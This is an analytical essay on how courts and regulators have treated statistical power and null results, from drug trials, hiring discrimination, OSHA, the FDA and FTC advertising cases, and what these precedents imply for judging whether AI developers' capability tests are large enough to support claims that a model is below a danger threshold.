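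The worst kind of post hoc power calculation treats the effect the study found as the true effect. This only restates the p-value. A result at the 5% level always gives a power of about 50%, and a weaker result gives less, so every study with a nonsignificant result looks underpowered. For RECORD, this method gives a power of 11%.

A power calculation based on a medically important effect is more useful, but it still doesn't account for the study's results. Suppose researchers run three trials, each with 1,000 people per group, and expect 3% of patients to have heart attacks without the drug. Each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and none shows a significant difference.

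| Trial | Heart attacks without the drug | Heart attacks with the drug | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.61 to 1.65 |
| B | 30 | 42 | 1.4 | 0.88 to 2.22 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.42 to 2.39 |

Trial A rules out a doubling of the risk, but trials B and C do not, although all three had the same planned power. Trial C had far fewer heart attacks than its designers expected. The same happened in RECORD, and the laboratory trial of AI assistance similarly had fewer successes than expected. Schachtman accepts that such studies are underpowered in one sense, but says the confidence interval then gives the real measure of their precision.

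Several nonsignificant results can be significant when pooled. If four trials each had trial B's result, pooling them would give an interval from 1.11 to 1.76, which excludes 1, the value for no effect. Done made a similar argument about Bendectin, and the patients' experts made it about Avandia. Schachtman agrees that pooling can help rule out chance, but he objects to experts who call a study underpowered and stop there, because low power does not establish a link between the drug and the injury.

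### Judging a test's design in court

These objections are sound for cases like Avandia, where the question is whether a drug causes harm and the answer depends on trial results. A charge of inadequate testing concerns the test's design, which the developer chose before there were results from which to calculate a confidence interval. Power is the proper measure of that choice because it describes a design before its results are known, which is also why Goodman and Berlin would not use it to interpret those results.

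Using statistical power to judge a study after its results are known has been compared to telling a lottery winner that buying the ticket was foolish. The comparison works for someone deciding what the winner is now worth. But a fund manager who puts clients' pensions into lottery tickets has done a bad job even if one of the tickets wins. A developer who releases a model after a test that would probably have missed a danger is in a similar position if the model turns out to be safe.

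The dispute hardly matters for the most common null result in AI testing, in which the model fails every attempt. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the 14% upper bound is also the success rate that the test had a 95% chance of detecting. Both figures depend only on the number of attempts, so the developer cannot answer a complaint about power by pointing to the interval. In an uplift trial the two figures can differ, because participants' scores may vary more or less than the developer expected.

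Schachtman's point about arbitrary effect sizes still applies to the design of a test. A regulator's expert could demand that a test detect a success rate of one in 10,000, just as a plaintiff's expert could choose a 1% increase in risk. The remedy is to take the rate from the developer's capability threshold. The expert in *DeLuca* did not choose the figure either, because the doubling of risk followed from the standard of proof.

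That doubling suits only the question of what caused one person's injury. If Avandia did raise the risk of heart attack by 43%, it would account for about 30% of the heart attacks among its users. Under Stapleton's reasoning, that share would be too small for a patient to win on population data alone, but it would be more than enough to concern a drug regulator. A test of a dangerous capability likewise needs a rate that suits the decision about safeguards. If the threshold is too vague to supply one, the experts must again choose their own, and most of Schachtman's objection applies again.

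He also argues that false negatives usually matter less in court, because a drug company does not have to prove that its product is harmless. A patient who shows that every trial was too small weakens the company's defence but still has no proof of injury. A developer that makes a ruling-out claim, however, has chosen to assert that the danger is absent. An authority challenging the test would still bear the burden of proof, but what it would have to prove is that the test was inadequate, and low power is direct evidence of that.

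None of the three opinions makes this distinction. Rufe, Wollman and Stapleton were deciding whether a jury could hear an expert's opinion about a drug's effects. Rufe came closest when she wrote that the best trials are designed and powered for the outcome in question, but she was ranking the evidence, not judging whether GSK had tested its drug properly. Even if the patients had proved that GSK's trials were badly designed, they would still have had to prove that Avandia caused heart attacks. A lawyer could cite these cases to show that a small study with a null result may be inconclusive, but not to show that running such a study was wrongful.

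### Small workforces

In discrimination cases, low power usually hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove discrimination. Plaintiffs, whether workers or the government suing on their behalf, often compare the people an employer hired with the people it could have hired. If the employer has made few decisions, even a large disparity may not be statistically significant.

The leading case is *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), in which the federal government accused a district in the suburbs of St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. If the pool of available teachers included the city, it was 15.4% Black, and the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers. Without the city, the pool was 5.7% Black and the expected number was about 23. The Supreme Court sent the case back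 to the trial court, partly to decide which comparison was right.

In a footnote, the Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, which indicate how much the number of Black teachers hired would normally vary by chance. The 15 teachers were more than six standard deviations below 62 but less than two below 23. The Court thought that, for large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a doubtful explanation. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025) equates these limits with p-values of about 5% and 0.3%.

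Hazelwood's figures show how much this test depends on the number of hires. If the 5.7% pool was right and the district hired Black teachers at half the rate that fair hiring would produce, the shortfall over two years and 405 hires would exceed two standard deviations about 73% of the time. In the second year alone, with 123 hires, it would do so only about 13% of the time, and a smaller employer could discriminate just as badly and nearly always pass.

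Courts of appeals have not treated this as a reason to excuse workers from producing better evidence. In *Stout v. Potter* (2002), the Ninth Circuit rejected statistics from a pool of 38 applicants, six of them women, because the sample was probably too small to produce significant results, and the women who had sued lost. If half the men in such a pool advanced to the next stage, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if none of the six women advanced. If the women's true chance of advancing were half the men's, none of the six would advance about 18% of the time.

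Some judges decide whether a sample is large enough by comparing it with the samples in earlier cases. The National Academies cite *Timmerman v. U.S. Bank*, a 2007 Tenth Circuit decision, as an example, and respond that a small sample can produce a significant result and that reliability does not depend on size alone. The size of an earlier sample is also a poor guide unless the disparity to be detected was similar in both cases.

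In a 1995 article that Schachtman Law quotes, the statistician Stephen Fienberg and two colleagues warned that separate tests on small groups of employees may miss illegal discrimination that is not extreme. They said that whoever decides the case should know how powerful each test was. This information would stop an employer from presenting a null result from a weak test as proof of fairness. To win, the workers would still need witnesses, documents or figures pooled over several years.

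A regulator trying to prove that a model had crossed a capability threshold would face the same difficulty as the workers, but a regulator alleging only that the test was inadequate would not. It is also fairer to hold a small sample against a developer than against an employer, because the developer chooses how many attempts to make when testing its model, while an employer does not set its number of hires to test itself for discrimination.

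### The advice judges receive

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* helps federal judges with technical evidence but does not bind them. The statistics chapter of the fourth edition, dated 31 December 2025, advises judges to consider a study's power so that they do not treat a lack of evidence of an effect as evidence that there is no effect. If a study with low power finds nothing significant, it may be fairer to call it inconclusive than negative. Failure to find an effect can be persuasive evidence that "there is nothing much to be found" if the study had a good chance of detecting a meaningful one.

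Schachtman had criticised similar advice in an earlier edition and hoped the next one would correct it. The current statistics chapter still tells judges to use power when reading finished studies. But it also says confidence intervals may be more valuable than significance tests, because they show the size of an effect and how precisely a study measured it. A judge who follows both pieces of advice would see that RECORD's interval excludes a doubling but not a 43% increase, which answers most of Schachtman's complaint.

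Some commentators have proposed setting the significance level so that false positives and false negatives are equally likely, arguing that this matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". The National Academies call this argument fallacious because an error rate describes how often a test goes wrong if a given hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The guide's other warning is about experts who cite weak results as proof of an effect. Some statisticians want to stop labelling results "significant" or "not significant", and some courts have taken this as a reason to admit almost any properly conducted study. The guide disagrees, because a result that chance could easily explain is not reliable evidence of a real effect. Very large p-values can therefore be a reason to keep such evidence from the jury, not just to give it little weight.

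A judge following this advice would probably call 20 failures in 20 attempts inconclusive if the threshold was a success rate of a few per cent. The judge would still need a legal rule, which statistical advice does not provide, to decide whether the developer should have made more attempts.

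## Regulators that set a minimum size for reassuring studies

Some regulators have specified what a study must be able to detect before it can reassure them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did this in the policy it adopted in January 1980 for deciding whether a substance causes cancer in workers. One part of the policy covers studies of exposed people that found no extra cancers, which OSHA calls "non-positive" rather than negative.

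OSHA's *Criteria for consideration of arguments on certain issues* allows the agency to consider a reassuring study of exposed workers only on three conditions. The workers must have been exposed for at least 20 years and observed for at least 30 years from the start of exposure. The study's supporters must document their reasons for predicting where in the body the substance would cause cancer. And the exposed group must have been large enough for the study to detect a 50% increase in cancer at any of the predicted sites.

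OSHA had good reason to be suspicious of null results. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying and Regulating Carcinogens* (1987), a report for Congress, recounts that arsenic, benzene and vinyl chloride all had negative studies before other research convinced most scientists that they cause cancer. Asbestos workers who didn't smoke showed no excess of lung cancer for the first 30 years after exposure, but five more years of observation revealed one. A larger group might not have helped, and a study that barely met OSHA's 30-year minimum could also have missed the danger.

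### What the 50% settles

The 50% figure settles which effect a study should have been able to detect. Manufacturers and trade unions therefore can't judge a study by a different threshold, such as a tripling of risk to defend a small study or a 1% increase to dismiss a large one.

The number of workers this requires depends on how common the cancer is. Suppose 1% of unexposed people would develop it during the study, and this rate is well known from national statistics. If the substance were harmless, 1,000 exposed workers would develop 10 cancers on average, and the study would need to find at least 16 for the excess to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the substance increased the risk by 50%, the average would be 15, so the study would usually miss the increase.

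| Exposed workers | Cancers expected if harmless | Cancers needed for significance | Chance of detecting a 50% increase | Increase with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40 | 79% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | over 99% | 27% |

For a cancer ten times rarer, each group would need ten times as many workers.

OSHA's rule specifies neither a significance level nor a minimum statistical power. On the most lenient reading, a group is large enough if an observed excess of exactly 50% would be significant, which takes about 1,400 workers in this example. Requiring 80% power raises that to about 3,000, and 95% power to about 5,400. The rule therefore leaves room for dispute, but far less than if each side could choose the effect size a study must detect.

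OSHA drops the size condition if someone uses a null result to put a numerical upper limit on the risk instead of arguing that there is none. It then asks for reliable data on how much of the substance the workers were exposed to. Dropping the size condition makes sense here because a small study produces a high upper limit.

The rule has outlasted much of the policy around it. In *Carcinogens* (1981), OSHA announced that it was deleting parts of the policy to conform to a Supreme Court decision on its benzene standard. In January 1983 the agency suspended the priority lists of suspect chemicals that OSHA (1980) had planned to publish. But OSHA still listed the section on null results among its regulations in July 2026.

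The policy may not have achieved much. Its framers hoped to shorten the debate over each chemical, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1987 OSHA had regulated only two workplace carcinogens, ethylene oxide and asbestos, since the policy was published. Many of the disputes were about how to interpret particular experiments, and general guidelines can't resolve those.

### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

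In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a limit on a study's result instead of a condition on its design. Avandia and other treatments had raised fears that drugs which lower blood sugar might also damage the heart. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease between patients who took the drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

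The guidance names no sample size, but a smaller trial is more likely to fail, even if the drug is harmless. If two equal groups have D heart events between them, split roughly evenly, the upper bound is approximately

R × e^(3.92/√D),

where R is the observed risk ratio. (With D/2 events in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 2/√D, and 1.96 times that is 3.92/√D.) The only way to shrink the second factor is to collect more events.

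The table shows how much difference this made for three drugs that the FDA (2018) reviewed. It applies the formula to the number of events in each drug's original application and in its later heart trial, assuming equal numbers of events in the drug and control groups.

| Drug | Events in original application | Upper bound if evenly split | Events in later heart trial | Upper bound if evenly split |
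|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

None of the original applications would have met the limit of 1.8 with an even split. They could have met it only if patients on the drug had a lower rate of heart events than the control group.

A maker also has to allow for bad luck, so it needs about 122 events to have a 90% chance of getting below 1.8 with a harmless drug. The trial of semaglutide before its approval set the same minimum and enrolled 3,297 patients. For a limit of 1.3, a maker needs about 611 events. If 2% of patients had an event each year, 122 events would take 6,100 patient-years and 611 would take over 30,000. The maker could reach the required number by enrolling more patients, running a longer trial or including higher-risk patients, as the FDA recommended.

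An uplift trial with no successes can pass a margin set in percentage points, but it fails one set as a ratio, because the confidence interval for a ratio is very wide when there are hardly any events. The review *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* therefore treats an underpowered study as a bar to approval.

A low upper bound isn't enough by itself, though. The FDA warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was under 1.8. A very large trial could produce such a result, but its lower bound would be about 1.25 or higher, which is evidence of harm.

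The limit also covered only the combined count of heart events. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, a systematic review, found that the trials had good power for the combined outcome but not always for individual ones such as heart attack or stroke.

### Why the FDA withdrew the limits

By October 2018, eight drugs had completed heart trials under the guidance. None of the trials showed an increase in the combined risk, and some showed a reduction. That month, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the limits were still appropriate. Committee members stressed that the agency still needed enough safety data before approval, but said its requirements after approval should depend on signs of risk in a drug's earlier studies.

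In March 2020 the FDA (2020) announced that it was replacing the guidance with a new draft. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) drops the two limits and recommends explicit minimum sizes. The final-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. The draft also recommends at least 600 patients with heart disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease.

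These numbers are easier to check than a confidence interval, but meeting them guarantees less. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 500 patients over two years could still affect about 0.6% of patients. Heart attacks happen even without the drug, so the increase in risk that a trial of fixed size can exclude depends on how many occur during it. The draft allows for this by saying that makers may sometimes need a minimum number of events to exclude a meaningful risk.

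The 2008 limits served a purpose. The old applications, with a few dozen events each, had left much more uncertainty about the risk than the eight trials did. The FDA could relax its demands because it had results from large trials to rely on.

### The ban that rested on 240 rats

Regulators can also lose a case because their own evidence is too limited. In 1982 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the use of urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation pumped into walls, in homes and schools. The foam gives off formaldehyde gas. The agency estimated that living for nine years in a home insulated with the foam could cause up to 51 extra cancers per million people.

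All the cancer data behind that estimate came from one experiment. Researchers exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde, and after two years 103 had nasal cancer. The agency put this result into a computer model to predict the risk to people at the much lower levels in homes, which averaged 0.08 parts per million.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban. The court thought the margin of error in such a small study was "inherently large", and that 20 more or fewer rats with cancer would have drastically altered the prediction. It held that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required", though it did not call the experiment worthless.

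The court was right to distrust the estimate, but the main source of uncertainty was predicting what would happen to people at less than a hundredth of the rats' dose. Testing even ten thousand rats at 14.3 parts per million would hardly have reduced that uncertainty. The sample size mattered much less. With 103 cancers in 240 rats, the 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate runs from about 37% to 49%, or roughly 15 rats either way, so a difference of 20 cancers would have been unlikely by chance.

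The court reasoned better about the industry's evidence. Eleven studies covering 10,000 workers had found no significant increase in cancer. The judges agreed with the agency that these studies were very unlikely to detect a risk of 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among the 10,000 workers is only 0.5, and even if there were no cases at all, the upper bound on the risk would be about 6 in 20,000.

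The ban had other faults. Of the 1,164 homes where the agency had formaldehyde measurements, 827 belonged to people who had complained, so they were a poor guide to the average home. The court also rejected the agency's finding about eye and throat irritation. CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, but the Fifth Circuit refused in June 1983.

The law behind the ban required "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts apply to many agency decisions, and the ruling has no force in Europe. But a developer could make the same argument against any regulator that re-tests its model. If the EU's AI Office ran a model on a task 20 times and it succeeded twice, that would prove the model can do the task, but not that its success rate is above 5%, because a model with a rate of exactly 5% would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice.

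The Office can avoid this difficulty by alleging only that the developer's test was too small, because that requires no new estimate of what the model can do.

### What a rule for AI would need

OSHA and the FDA both had a harm that doctors could diagnose and count. People broadly agree on the harms that AI thresholds are meant to prevent, but developers can count only successes at stand-in tasks. The gap between those tasks and the harms resembles the gap between a rat breathing 14.3 parts per million and a family breathing 0.08. A rule could set the number of attempts without bringing the tasks any closer to the harms.

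Both agencies also set an effect size, which most AI thresholds do not. The EU Code of Practice mentions statistical power but does not specify what effect a test should be able to detect. The agencies needed judgment to choose their numbers. Most of the FDA's advisers in 2008 thought an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, and the agency chose 1.3. An AI regulator could make a similar choice and defend it as a judgment about tolerable risk.

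It could even copy the FDA's two stages. A developer might have to rule out a 5% success rate before release, which takes 59 attempts without a success, and a 1% rate soon afterwards, which takes 299. But for tests that run on a computer, doing the smaller test first would save little, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them as a drug maker can recall pills. Two stages make more sense for uplift trials, where recruiting people takes months.

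The statistics of repeated attempts are at least as well understood as those of cancer studies, but elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities, is less well understood. Toxicologists face a comparable problem, since an experiment with 50 animals in each group will miss a rise in tumours from 1% to 10% about 73% of the time. They compensate by giving the highest dose the animals can tolerate, and sometimes add a group exposed to a known carcinogen to check that the animals are sensitive. The US National Cancer Institute's guidelines define a tolerable dose, which among other things should reduce weight gain by no more than 10%. Developers have no equivalent standard for judging when they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities.

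OSHA would disregard a small study, and the FDA could withhold approval from a maker that had nothing better, but neither treated running one as an offence. Developers in the EU and California don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a rule that only excluded small tests as evidence would affect them little unless the law also required them to show that the model was below the threshold.

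## Advertising law, where an inadequate test is itself the violation

American law lets companies sell most products without proving that they work, but a company that advertises a benefit must have evidence for it. The US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on advertising (FTC, 1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before making it. The FTC reasons that a factual claim about a product implies that the company has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A company that advertises a 12-hour battery without testing it has therefore broken the law even if the battery does last 12 hours.

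The FTC can also charge an advertiser with making a false claim, in which case evidence from any date counts. If the charge is lack of support, the case depends on the evidence the company had when it made the claim. Later proof that the claim was true doesn't clear the company, although once such proof exists the FTC will often seek a narrower order or not bring a case. The FTC may also use later studies to judge how good the original evidence was, but a company can't replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence.

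How much evidence a company needs depends on how it words its claim. If it says only that a product works (an efficacy claim), the FTC weighs the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount experts would consider reasonable. If it says that tests prove the product works (an establishment claim), it must have the proof it describes. If it says only that a benefit is "medically proven", it needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field, as Srinivasan (2015) explained for a federal appeals court in Washington in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*.

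### POM Wonderful's studies

The makers of POM Wonderful pomegranate juice spent more than $35 million on medical research and sponsored over 100 studies. Between 2003 and 2010 they advertised the juice and related supplements as a way to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Six studies were the most important in the case.

| Lead researcher and subject | People | Comparison | Result |
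|---|---|---|---|
| Aviram, thickness of artery walls | 19 | Nine people who drank no juice, not randomised | Fell by up to 30% with juice, rose 9% without |
| Ornish, thickness of artery walls | 73 | Randomised, placebo | No significant difference |
| Davidson, thickness of artery walls | 289 | Randomised, placebo | No significant difference |
| Ornish, blood flow to the heart | 45 | Randomised, placebo | Better on one of three measures |
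| Pantuck, growth of prostate cancer | 46 | None | Doubling time of a tumour marker rose from 15 to 54 months |
| Padma-Nathan, erectile dysfunction | 53 | Each man tried juice and placebo | 47% reported improvement with juice, 32% with placebo |

POM kept advertising the 30% figure after the two larger trials had found no significant effect, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009 that mentioned neither trial. Davidson's team did find thinner artery walls among some high-risk patients who drank the juice, but only by 4% to 9%, and warned that it had not planned those comparisons.

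The FTC decided that experts would want at least one randomised controlled trial before accepting that a food treats or prevents these diseases, and that none of the studies POM cited was good enough. POM objected that such trials were too expensive to require for food. Srinivasan replied that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make. A company that can't afford a trial can still advertise weaker evidence if it clearly discloses the limitations. The FTC said it might have accepted a statement that the evidence was inconclusive, but it did not accept words like "promising" and "initial" beside glowing descriptions of the results.

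### What more participants would have fixed

One of POM's own experts called Aviram's study "not at all conclusive", partly because it was so small. With ten people in one group and nine in the other, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. Davidson's trial had the same chance of detecting a difference about a quarter of that size. The effects reported in small studies also tend to be exaggerated, because an effect has to look large to reach significance in a small sample. But a larger sample would not have made up for the lack of random assignment and a placebo in Aviram's study. Without random assignment, the juice drinkers might have differed from the others in ways that affected their arteries.

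The flaw in Pantuck's study was entirely in its design. All 46 men had already been treated for prostate cancer, and the marker's doubling time commonly lengthens after surgery or radiation, regardless of what patients drink. Because the study had no control group, adding more patients could not have separated the effect of the juice from that of the treatment.

The other two studies had both kinds of fault. In Ornish's blood-flow study, the placebo group started with significantly worse blood flow, an imbalance that is less likely in larger groups. Ornish also stopped the study after three months instead of twelve because POM's owners did not provide the promised funding. POM then advertised only the favourable measure. Padma-Nathan's main result just missed significance (p = 0.058), and the same pattern in about 57 men instead of 53 would have reached it. But that result came from a single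 question not validated as a measure of erectile function. On a validated 15-question measure, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 72% of the time, and POM left that result out of its publicity.

Neither the FTC nor the court set a minimum number of participants, so the case is a better precedent on missing controls and selective reporting than on statistical power.

POM also wanted to show that an effect existed, so a small sample made its case harder whenever it needed a significant result. A developer wants to show that an ability is absent, and a small sample makes that easier unless the developer bears the burden of proof, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose. The substantiation rule fits their approach because it requires anyone who makes a claim to have evidence for it.

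### One trial, but not always two

The FTC had also barred POM from claiming that a product treats or prevents a disease without at least two randomised trials showing significant results. Srinivasan upheld the demand for one trial, because POM's earlier claims had been deceptive without one. He rejected the blanket demand for two under the First Amendment, which requires a reasonable fit between a restriction on advertising and its purpose.

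Srinivasan wrote that two trials provide more certainty than one, but three would provide more than two. A fixed rule requiring two trials could stop POM from telling customers about a benefit that a single large, excellent trial had established. The FTC's experts had testified that one trial could be enough for the prostate and erectile claims, and that only the heart claims needed two. Srinivasan left the FTC free to require two trials when it had a specific reason, as it had in earlier cases about painkillers, where results depend on patients' subjective reports.

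He was right that there is nothing special about requiring two trials. A useless product has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, and one chance in 1,600 of doing so in two. A single trial with a p-value of about 0.001 offers similar protection against luck, but less against a flaw in how one team ran its trial, which is the better reason to require a second. A regulator that required 299 attempts in testing for every dangerous ability would face the same objection the FTC did.

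### Prevagen, where the trial failed

Quincy Bioscience sells Prevagen, a supplement containing a jellyfish protein, as a memory aid. Advertising Law Updates' *Brain Claims Enjoined* reports that, according to the government's complaint, the company relied mainly on one placebo-controlled study. According to the allegations summarised in the Second Circuit's *FTC v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Co* (2019), people taking Prevagen did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any of nine computerised tasks in that study. After seeing the results, Quincy ran more than 30 analyses. Most also found nothing significant, but a few small groups did better on particular tasks.

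One would expect about that result from a supplement with no effect. Thirty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and a 53% chance of producing at least one that favours the supplement.

The FTC and New York's Attorney General sued Quincy in January 2017, and a trial judge dismissed the case that September. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Co* explains that the judge relied on the subgroup results. According to the consumer group CSPI, he reasoned that the later analyses raised the risk of error but did not show that Quincy's claims were wrong. A developer could similarly argue that a small test's high chance of missing a danger does not prove that it missed one.

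The appeals court reinstated the case in 2019. The court found it plausible that the failed trial contradicted Quincy's claims that Prevagen improves memory, and that Quincy had deceived customers by saying it had clinical support. Because the trial's main result went against Quincy, the court did not have to decide whether a raised risk of error would have been enough by itself.

In March 2024 a jury found that Quincy lacked support for each of the eight statements at issue, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by the advertising watchdog TINA.org. But the jury found only two statements materially misleading under New York law, the claims that Prevagen reduces memory problems associated with ageing and that it is clinically shown to do so. The trial judge, Louis Stanton, barred all eight nationwide. He explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Company, Inc* (U.S.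 District Court for the Southern District of New York) that the other six also tended to deceive and that banning them would help prevent future violations. He imposed no financial penalties, partly because the evidence showed the defendants intended no harm.

The verdict gives only partial support to the idea that an unsupported claim is wrong in itself, because the jury found that six statements lacked evidence but were not materially misleading. Quincy appealed, calling the ban on those six "punishment without liability". *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, describes the hearing on 26 February 2026, at which one judge asked whether the FTC Act requires a deceptive claim to be material. The court had not ruled by mid-March.

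### Bayer, where the government asked for too much

Bayer sold a probiotic supplement called Phillips' Colon Health, claiming it helps defend against occasional constipation, diarrhoea, gas and bloating. A 2007 settlement about another product required Bayer to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for all its supplement claims. In 2014 the government asked a court to hold Bayer in contempt for violating that settlement. The government had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

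The government's expert, Loren Laine, said that Bayer needed a trial meeting eight requirements, including a placebo group, the exact product on sale and participants similar to the intended customers. Laine knew of no dietary supplement that had been tested in such a trial. He was not an expert in probiotics and had not consulted the FTC's guidance for supplement makers, in which the agency says there is "no fixed formula" for the studies a company needs.

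Linares (2015) ruled for Bayer in *United States of America v. Bayer Corporation*. The settlement did not mention randomised trials, and the government did not disclose Laine's standard until it filed its contempt motion. Linares held that the government could not base a contempt case on "a lone expert" with a standard nobody in the industry had seen. Bayer had also produced nearly 100 studies, mostly of the same species of bacteria, and two experts who considered its evidence sufficient.

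Low statistical power helped Bayer in this case. A study of its product in just over 100 people had found no significant benefit, and Bayer's expert Brian Fennerty explained that the study was underpowered. Judge Linares reasonably accepted that it did not undercut Bayer's claim, though it was not evidence that the product worked either. An AI developer would have more trouble using Fennerty's argument, because it relies on its null results as evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, whereas Bayer was trying to discount a null result.

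If a regulator's only support for a minimum of 299 attempts were one statistician's opinion, it could lose for the same reason the government lost against Bayer. It would have a better chance with a standard that the developer had promised to follow or that evaluators had widely accepted before the test.

### "Testing shows the model is below the threshold"

A developer that put this sentence on a product page would be making an establishment claim. Twenty failed attempts could support that claim only if specialists in AI evaluation would accept them as showing that the model was below the threshold.

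The substantiation rule is attractive because a company violates it as soon as it publishes an unsubstantiated claim. The FTC would not need to find the dangerous ability or a victim. It also would not need to show that the developer knew its test was too small, since Srinivasan notes that liability is strict when the FTC seeks only an order to stop. By contrast, SB 53's ban on misleading statements excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

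The moral argument for such a rule also applies outside advertising. People who hear that tests have ruled out a danger may take fewer precautions than if they had heard that nobody knew. They lose the chance to decide how to respond to the uncertainty, even if the danger turns out not to exist. A developer that ran the same 20 attempts and claimed nothing would not have misled them in this way or broken the substantiation rule. The rule therefore covers only whether the test could support what the developer said about it, not whether the test was well designed.

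Applying the rule to AI safety claims raises several problems. The rule protects buyers, and the FTC must normally show that a claim would matter to their decision to buy. A company choosing a coding assistant may not care whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and most of the people at risk are not customers. The FTC presumes that advertisers wouldn't make a claim unless they thought it mattered to consumers. That reasoning is weaker for a system card, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk assessments. A court might also decide that a system card is not advertising, in which case the First Amendment would protect it more strongly. The FTC could more easily challenge a launch announcement, as it did POM's press releases and websites.

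The standard in POM also came from established medical fields, where cardiologists and urologists could testify about what evidence their colleagues would require. AI evaluators can agree on the arithmetic of 20 failures, but not on which tasks are good stand-ins for an attack or how much elicitation is enough. A developer could call experts who accept its methods, as Bayer did. But if specialists cannot agree on what would show that a model is below a threshold, their disagreement is also a reason not to claim that testing has shown it. The developer could say instead that it found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

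Many system cards are also more candid than POM's ads. Anthropic's caveats about Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's about its GPT-4 trial are much closer to "inconclusive" than to "promising". The FTC judges the overall impression an ad leaves, so a developer would face more legal risk if it put "ruled out" in a headline and the caveats in an appendix.

### AI companies so far

The FTC has used the substantiation rule against AI companies, but in cases about how well their products work. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In August 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found the detector was 53% accurate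 on general-purpose text. Both companies settled, so no court decided how much testing would have been enough.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have challenged a claim that a model was below a capability threshold. Such a case might come too late to affect the model involved. The Prevagen litigation took almost eight years to produce an order, and a developer would replace its model many times in that period. A first order also often carries no fine. A court dismissed the FTC's demand for money from Quincy in 2021 because of a Supreme Court ruling in another case, whereas Bayer paid $3.2 million in 2007 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order. For a developer, an order would mainly affect later models, because an unsupported claim about any of them could then bring a penalty.
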